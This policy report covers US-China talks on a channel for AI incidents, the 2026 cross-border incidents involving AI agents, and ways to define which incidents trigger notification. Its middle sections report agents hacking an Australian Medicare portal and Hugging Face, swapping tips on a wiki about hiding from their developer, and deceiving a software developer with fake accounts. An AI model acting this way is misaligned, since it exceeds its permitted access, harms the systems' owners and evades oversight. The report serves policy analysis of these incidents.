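# International agreements on frontier AI incidents and how to verify them

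## What an AI incident agreement is, and what states have agreed so far

An AI incident agreement sets out what states must do when an artificial intelligence system causes serious harm or creates an urgent danger of it. These duties can range from calling the other government to shutting a system down. Governments have had similar arrangements for nuclear accidents and dangerous encounters between warships for decades, but have only begun to make them for AI. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but as of mid-November neither had said publicly what counts as an incident or what happens after a warning arrives.

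Such agreements matter most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Developers train a general-purpose model on huge amounts of text, code and other data, not for a single task, so the same model can draft a contract, write software or look for security holes in someone else's. Companies also build systems called agents by connecting these models to tools and letting them work through long tasks on their own. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute (processing power, usually counted in operations or in chips), which few companies can afford. The finished model is a file of numbers, called the weights, that is fairly easy to steal, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

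In this report, an AI incident is an event in which the malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes harm or creates an urgent danger of it. Examples include a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network, a spy copying a model's weights, and an agent doing something nobody asked for. This last kind of incident has already happened across a border. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. There are also near misses, which almost cause serious harm and reveal a fault that could cause it elsewhere. If an agent gets out of its test environment and engineers stop it in time, no foreign state is harmed, but a rival's laboratory may be running a system with the same weakness.

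### Treaties, political commitments and limits

An agreement on AI can be a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Even a document titled "memorandum" can be a treaty if the parties meant to bind themselves legally. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong and must end the breach and make some form of reparation to the other side. A state that breaks a political commitment has no such legal duty, but it damages its reputation and loses whatever the other side stops doing in response. Political commitments are quicker to make, particularly for an American president, who needs two thirds of the Senate to approve a formal treaty, but the next president can drop them just as quickly.

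Incident agreements also differ from development limits in what triggers their duties. A development limit, such as a cap on training compute or a ban on giving a system control of certain weapons, restricts how AI is built or used whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident agreement leaves both sides free to build what they like until something happens, which makes it much easier to sign. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president room to approve talks. Some clauses combine the two approaches by imposing a limit only after an incident, such as requiring a company to suspend a model that has escaped control. Negotiators who cannot agree on a cap might still agree on such a clause.

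### What the agreement has to do

If agents built on an American company's model got into the control network of a Chinese electricity operator without anyone at the company intending it, someone in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and have perhaps a few hours to decide what it was. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, worried about a case much like this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026. He could not see how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

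An agreement first has to define its trigger, the condition that obliges a party to notify or to act, so that it covers this case but not every ordinary hack. The company will probably know about the incident before Washington does, so the company needs a duty to report to its own government, and Washington needs a duty to send a notification, a message telling the other government that an incident has happened or may be happening. Beijing has good reason to doubt that message, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. The agreement therefore needs verification, which means any process that gives one party grounds to believe that another is telling the truth or keeping a rule. It also has to set out the response, including who cuts the agents off, who helps the operator, and whether Beijing holds back in the meantime. Finally, the two governments need a way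 to settle any remaining disagreement about what happened or who should pay. They can talk, ask a neutral body to establish the facts, or go to arbitration, where a neutral panel makes a decision that both have agreed in advance to accept.

The order of the steps matters because an early failure undermines every later one. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, made this argument in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks between China and the US. If the two sides mean different things by "major risk", they cannot coordinate on it. Without notifications, they cannot build up the record of cases they need to learn how such failures develop. The need for that record is a reason to have a channel even if it is never used in a crisis.

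### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met for talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They exchanged views on risks and announced no joint result. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a narrow development limit in the sense above, and it included no commitment to report anything.

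Under President Trump, the subject came back through trade diplomacy. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit led with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the summit as probably the first of four meetings between Trump and Xi that year. For AI, the summit was useful mostly because it gave officials a date to work towards, Xi's return visit in September.

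On Sunday 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. He left export controls on chips out of it, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges held alongside the trade consultations.

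Those consultations ran until 23 September, and Xi's state visit ended two days later. The White House published its list of results late on the 25th, Washington time, and Beijing published its own the next day. Both lists included a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

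On 28 September, China's commerce ministry gave more details about the dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it under the existing trade consultation mechanism, and the first session had already taken place. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as inaugural, but the Chinese account looks right, since both governments had written of the "next" exchange.

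Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the dialogue aims to create a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026), he also told the audience that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences and that competition would continue.

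Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Their agreement on AI is known chiefly from Bessent, who described it to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement, so none shows which version was meant. In the same article, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that, without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders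 under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

After Shenzhen, the two governments had a channel for incidents that was set out in writing but had no rules. They also had an unwritten limit on military use, which had some substance.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the round went ahead that day or what resulted. The G20 has not changed anything yet either. Its leaders' summit near Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again, is scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026).

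### Two texts, two names

For September, the United States and China published separate lists instead of a single document that both had approved. The American list is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, whose items Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted. The Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). China's State Council, the central government, published the same wording on AI, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American wording.

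| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
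| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No item |

The obvious difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Four days after the summit, Trump signed an order replacing the old term with the new one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order. Beijing did not adopt it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", which does not commit China to anything.

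The difference in wording probably doesn't matter much in practice, as both governments plainly mean the same technology. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" differently, to mean a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting an awkward failure could claim that the system was nowhere near that. A line in a definitions clause stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this.

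Both governments agreed "to establish" a channel, but neither undertook to use it. The lists don't oblige anyone to send a warning, answer one or do anything within a given time, and nothing in their form suggests that the governments intended to be legally bound. Under the definition at the start of this section, the September result is a political commitment to build part of an incident agreement, and the governments have yet to write the duties.

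### What each government wants

The US wants to keep the arrangement small. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China's position was the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both this and Xi's more measured statement at the White House that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). After Shenzhen, however, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb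 in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China supports the United Nations as the main channel and regards talks with Washington as one path among others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi has also asked for cooperation on the technology itself. Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'* reports that he said in Washington that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, and should work together against misuse. In Shenzhen he again called for cooperation and for guarding against safety risks, according to CNA's *China warns US against imposing new tariffs*. The chip controls that Bessent kept out of the September talks are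 a large part of what Xi means by guarding against each other.

Other states took up the matter at the UN in September 2026, when the Security Council held a session on AI and 22 countries issued a joint statement, which is at most a political commitment. Meanwhile, the two governments whose companies lead the field were settling their own arrangement elsewhere.

A bilateral duty to warn needs no world body to run it, so Kratsios's objection does not apply to it. The objection would apply if the parties wanted a neutral inspector to check reports or a neutral panel to decide disputes. Either would give someone outside the two governments a say over American companies, which this administration has already said it will resist. Anyone drafting for these two parties should expect the early jobs to be negotiable and the last ones, inspection and dispute settlement, to be hard to agree on.

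### What the public texts leave open

The largest gap is the lack of an agreed trigger, meaning a definition of which incidents the agreement would cover. The American proposal of 20 September concerned incidents that count as national security threats. The lists of 25 and 26 September do not include that qualifier, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents. Under the American proposal, a theft of weights would surely qualify, while a chatbot failure that hurt many people might not. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Bessent has said future talks could address how to handle uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, but naming these threats does not define a trigger.

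It is also unclear which incidents each country would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes Bessent's idea as each side warning about incidents involving "its models". A country harmed by the other side's model would then have no duty to warn, even if it noticed the incident first. In the power-grid case above, Beijing would have the evidence, but the duty to warn would fall on Washington.

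In mid-November the public statements did not show who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) had made a similar complaint the day after the summit, adding that nobody knew what kind of notification each side would give. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short and that the specifics would have to wait for November. Yuyuan Tantian's own agenda for that round was sensible and covered which events to report, how fast, what information to share, and what happens to a party that fails to report.

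The two countries are also negotiating a military channel. In September their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", and a working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Progress has been slow, partly because officials within the American administration disagree, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A general might take an AI agent inside a power grid for a cyberattack, while an engineer might take it for a software fault, but neither September list connects the two channels. If officers are not told about warnings sent through the AI channel, those warnings may reach others before the people who need them.

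Using the trade track also has a drawback. Bessent and He have access to their leaders that a technical committee would lack, which probably explains how the channel was set up within days. But they also handle the tariff dispute. Their trade truce expires in January 2027, and in late November Beijing was already protesting against reports of new American tariffs. Neither government has said whether the AI channel would stay open if the trade talks broke down.

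## The cross-border AI incidents of 2026

Negotiators in Washington and Beijing had real examples of the incidents their channel might cover. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing broke into, or tried to break into, computers belonging to an Australian government agency, an American software company and several public databases. As far as anyone knows, nobody had told the agents to do this, and in the best-documented case nobody noticed for weeks.

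### The Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Researchers used the agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website to look up totals such as spending on drugs. In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI gave the model research questions like those users might ask, including how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

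The model had trouble finding the figure. OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, that the model found a way into the non-public part of the service, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. It was still looking for the original figure. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it as an agent that "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

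Most of the timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructed it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date on which the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency, heard about the breach. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* gives the minister's date, and National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* gives the briefing's. All dates are in Australian time, so the breach is dated 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

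| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the breach on file by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and informs the Signals Directorate | 88 |
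| 17 September | The news reaches the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Press reports usually put OpenAI's delay at 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The elapsed time was just under 83 days. TechRadar dates the discovery to 11 August and the documents date it to 12 August, probably because of the time difference.

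For 54 days nobody seems to have known about the breach, and for another 29 only OpenAI did. The report then took nine days to get from a mailbox to the prime minister's office. A duty to notify could not have shortened the first period, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. It could have shortened the second, which would have been worthwhile because the flaw in the portal was still unfixed. Services Australia's testers confirmed the flaw in mid-September, so any other intruder who found it over the summer could have used it too.

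OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It said it had waited so that it could investigate and give the government a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The wait did not produce a full account. The email of 10 September said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the statement of 29 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Either OpenAI learned something in between or the email was wrong. An early warning marked as provisional would have been no less accurate and would have arrived a month sooner.

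Albanese complained about where OpenAI had sent its notice as well as when. The company had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs about security flaws, and its email described a "security vulnerability", so it probably looked like many others. Gallagher said that officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. OpenAI did have better contacts in the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. By then the company's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks, but it is unclear whether Altman knew. In the tabled messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to.

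The damage appears to have been small. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agents' dealings with three other public bodies appeared to have been "entirely normal". Five days later, however, OpenAI said in a statement that the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales had returned operational logs to the model. It also could not say how much of the data its agents took from Victoria's health department should have been accessible to them.

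At the third body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed. OpenAI decided this did not meet its own criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". This was a near miss on a government's systems, and OpenAI, whose agents had made the attempt, was left to decide whether it qualified for disclosure.

Albanese ordered an urgent review. The taskforce included the national cyber security coordinator, the Signals Directorate and Services Australia itself, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government also sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that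 on 10 November the government accepted all of the review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting by AI companies and a new regulator that can impose penalties. Legislation is due in 2027. Until then, companies can choose whether to disclose incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October.

Albanese promised "legal consequences" in September, Hall reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, but none seem likely for this breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hall that the two sides ought to be able to sort the matter out because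 Australia wants OpenAI in the country. OpenAI benefited greatly from that goodwill, which it could not have counted on if the agent had written files to a Chinese ministry's server.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing billions of old training and test runs, which it began doing because of an incident in July. In that incident, OpenAI's agents, including a released model and a more capable unreleased one, got out of their controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-source AI models and data. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, the agents had become fixated on solving a test problem.

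*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the hack of Hugging Face to 9–13 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, about a week after the hack ended, that its agents were responsible, according to Nolan (2026), *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*. Hugging Face detected the unauthorised access to its systems and made the hack public. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

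The hack ended a longer episode. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes two months in which agents moved unnoticed through several systems, including a computer cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

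OpenAI limited that inquiry to the week of the attack and the researchers to a few days in its offices. The researchers used AI models to help sift the evidence, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the models were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months in less depth, so the main account of most of that period comes from the company whose agents were responsible.

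Hugging Face is based in New York, so no foreign government had an obvious complaint. But people all over the world download models from it, so if the agents had tampered with those files, which nobody says they did, many governments would have had grounds to complain.

After the hack, OpenAI disabled the unreleased model, paused some of its training and tightened its controls. It also adopted a framework for reporting such behaviour and disclosed six more incidents under it. In late September it expected its review of past runs to take a few more months, so it may still notify other victims.

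### Other developers, and a government's own test

Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. It has not named them, so other governments can't tell from the disclosure whether any are in their territory. Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems, according to The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal*.

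In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests what advanced models can do, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise when the model attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to persuade the project's developer that the code was harmless. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky* reports that the model's own guardrails kept it from attacking a major public software repository, but that without firmer limits it continued the rest of the attack.

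The institute discovered this incident itself, after its staff saw strange traffic coming out of the test environment and investigated. It admitted fault and says no harm resulted. This is a better record than OpenAI's in Australia, where nothing was found until a search through old runs.

This case would be hard to handle under the kind of agreement Bessent has described, in which each side warns about incidents involving its models. The model was American, but a British institute was running it and had all the evidence. If the duty to warn had fallen on the developer's government, the United States would have had to report an incident it might have known nothing about. If it had fallen on the government of the country where the system was running, Britain would have had to report it, and the institute would in effect have been reporting itself.

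### What outsiders found

Some of these events were discovered only because people with no access to the companies looked for them. In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had used it since May as a message board to swap tips, including some on hiding their behaviour from the company. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. A moderator started deleting the agents' pages in June, and the agents responded by making backups, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?*.

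That moderator was probably the first person outside OpenAI to see any of this, and may well have mistaken it for spam. The researchers published on 4 September. According to Engadget, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had already known for weeks and kept quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI oversight, published its findings on 23 September, the day Albanese spoke in New York. Cable and colleagues had examined tens of thousands of queries that agents appear to have left in the public records of a web-scanning service. They found three attempted hacks, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, a site that republishes American government data, and the Australian health institute. They tied the last two to a swarm of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. In each case the agents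 were doing ordinary research and tried hacking when they could not get the data otherwise.

In the records, Cable and colleagues also found clear signs of agents getting round access limits on 6 March, about two months before any incident then known, and weaker signs in November 2025. Similar traffic continued until at least 16 September, weeks after OpenAI had announced its stricter controls, but it may not have come from the same company's agents.

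A second batch came a week later. The main case in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) is the US Department of Education, whose website received more than 200,000 requests from agents on 17 June, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

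In the other case, agents searching for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 tried a handful of equally crude attacks on Library and Archives Canada. Cable and colleagues suspect the agents were OpenAI's but don't attribute the attempts to the company with confidence. Canada therefore has no confirmed developer with whom to raise the near miss.

Outside detection has limits. Transluce could see only what the agents did through public services that keep open records, and Cable and colleagues say they can't rule out successful hacks by other routes. The three targets in their first report don't include the Medicare portal, the one Australian system that an agent is known to have broken into. Evidence of that breach came from OpenAI's own logs.

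In October, models from Chinese developers were implicated as well. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's finding that models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, along with xAI's Grok, had tried to get around registration and bot checks during runs of a public benchmark. None of these attempts is known to have succeeded. Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark on it, so when a Chinese model probes a foreign website, its operator may not be in China.

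### Who told whom

The public record does not show any government warning another in these cases. OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency, and outside researchers mostly informed the public. In the table, "grounds to complain" means only that an agent harmed one state's institutions or residents and that another state might be responsible for the agent. It does not imply that the harmed state could obtain redress.

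| Event | First to notice | Who told whom, and when | Grounds to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by day 54 | OpenAI told Services Australia on day 83 | Australia, to the US |
| Australian health institute, 20–21 June | OpenAI, in its August review | Transluce told the public after three months | Australia, to the US |
| DseWiki, from late May | A moderator, in June | Von Arx and Byrd told the public after three months | The wiki's home state, to the US |
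| Hugging Face, 9–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face told the public, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later | None, as both companies are American |
| UK institute's test, July | The institute | The institute published a technical report | The software developer's home state, to the UK |
| US Department of Education, 17 June | Transluce | Transluce told the department on day 100 | None, if the agents were OpenAI's |
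| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | Transluce told the public after about four months | Canada, but to whom is unclear |

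## Deciding which incidents trigger the agreement

OpenAI decided for itself that it did not need to disclose its agents' failed attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An incident agreement takes that decision away from companies, and partly from governments, by specifying in advance which events must be disclosed. Negotiators have to define the trigger without knowing what the next incident will look like, and the official who applies it will probably have only a few hours and incomplete information.

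A trigger that is too narrow lets a government keep quiet about something the other side badly needs to know, while one that is too broad produces so many warnings that nobody reads them. The definitions already in use differ mainly in which of these mistakes they risk.

### Definitions already in use

The broadest definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can affect health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment, and it doesn't have to be large.

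The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so, which covers almost anything. In May 2026, the OECD's monitor of AI news stories labelled a report that Washington and Beijing were considering AI talks as a hazard, because the talks concerned risks that might one day cause harm (*US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises*, 2026). This label is harmless in a news database, but if hazards triggered the agreement, the two governments would have to notify each other of their own negotiations. The trigger could be limited to "serious" hazards, which techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* describes as those that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The potential harm would then have to be more severe, but it would still only have to be plausible.

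The EU's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", which is defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains this wording for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. It was not written for general-purpose models, but the definition's wording is the same for both. "Indirectly" includes cases where a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. "Irreversible" excludes many disruptions. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include lost records that nobody can reconstruct and a substation that takes years to replace.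 If an AI agent blacked out a Chinese city and engineers restored the power by morning, the blackout would not count as a disruption of infrastructure in this sense, even though the Chinese government would want to be notified during the blackout.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. People often summarise its reporting rule as "50 deaths or a billion dollars", which is not quite right. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), those figures define a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. What developers have to report is a "critical safety incident", which can happen in four ways:

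- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone is hurt. The committee's analysis lists this among the concessions to the bill's opponents, who got several categories narrowed to cases of actual harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report it until someone was injured. The law's whistleblower provisions, in the text published by FindLaw, are slightly broader and also count property damage after a theft.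 Even so, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists the high threshold for catastrophic risk among the law's limitations.

China's thresholds for a catastrophe look similar. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) puts the threshold at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which it describes as consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan. Negotiators could probably agree on a figure quickly. But a threshold this high would be of little use in a warning system, because the other government has usually heard about an incident by the time dozens of people have died.

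Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wrote *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* soon after the Beijing summit in May 2026. The paper defines an incident as a "discrete event" in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. An event can therefore qualify before it causes any harm. The definition leaves out slow-onset problems, such as a model whose performance gradually degrades, because those need sustained work rather than an emergency call. Elmgren and Koh would also use other mechanisms for clearly adversarial incidents that a government has attributed to a state.

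The Medicare portal breach shows how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | Does harm have to happen first? | Does it cover the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Yes, but minor harm is enough | Probably, as minor harm to property |
| OECD, AI hazard | No | Yes |
| EU, serious incident | Yes | Probably not, as nothing irreversible happened |
| California, critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | No, as nobody was hurt |
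| Elmgren and Koh | No | No, as it needed no large-scale response |

### Eight criteria and three outcomes

A definition gives a yes or a no. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a sequence of tests instead. They work at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, and they started from 27 candidate criteria and kept eight. An incident can end in escalation, which mobilises an international response, in an alert, which sends other countries information or support, or in a discard, which means no international action. Assessors take the criteria in order:

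1. Was AI a cause? Assessors record their confidence as high, medium or low. If it is low, they keep the case open and look for more evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? Many laws exclude military uses. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Has an immediate condition been met? There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of the weights of a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, without confirmed containment; and a developer that lacks confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. Any one means escalation, whether or not harm has occurred.
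4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Assessors look for an earlier incident with the same root cause. They go back about 30 days for a shared technical cause such as the same model, 60 for a similar kind of deployment, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. If they find one, they add the harms together.
5. How bad is the harm? Assessors first check that it falls in a recognised category, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and then grade it on a five-level scale. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) means escalation.
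6. Is it crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two jurisdictions means escalation. If there is harm in only one but it is still spreading towards others, the case escalates when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise becomes an alert.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, the case escalates even though nothing is spreading.
8. Was it a near miss? If the averted harm would have been severe, and the same weakness could exist in other developers' systems, the result is an alert. Everything else is a discard.

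Gomez and colleagues measure irreversible harm with a number, *D*, which runs from 0 when everything can be recovered to 1 when nothing can. Assessors estimate it for four layers in turn: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the damage to society. If control is permanently lost, *D* is 1 for every later layer. Overall damage is *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the baseline cost per victim, *N* the number of victims and *C*ᵣ the cost of getting to a new normal. Suppose an incident hits 1,000 firms at $10,000 each and recovery costs $1 million. The damage comes to $3 million if a fifth of the loss is permanent and $11 million if all of it is. Nobody knows on the first day how much of the loss will be permanent, so assessors use the highest value of *D* that fits the first reports and revise it later.

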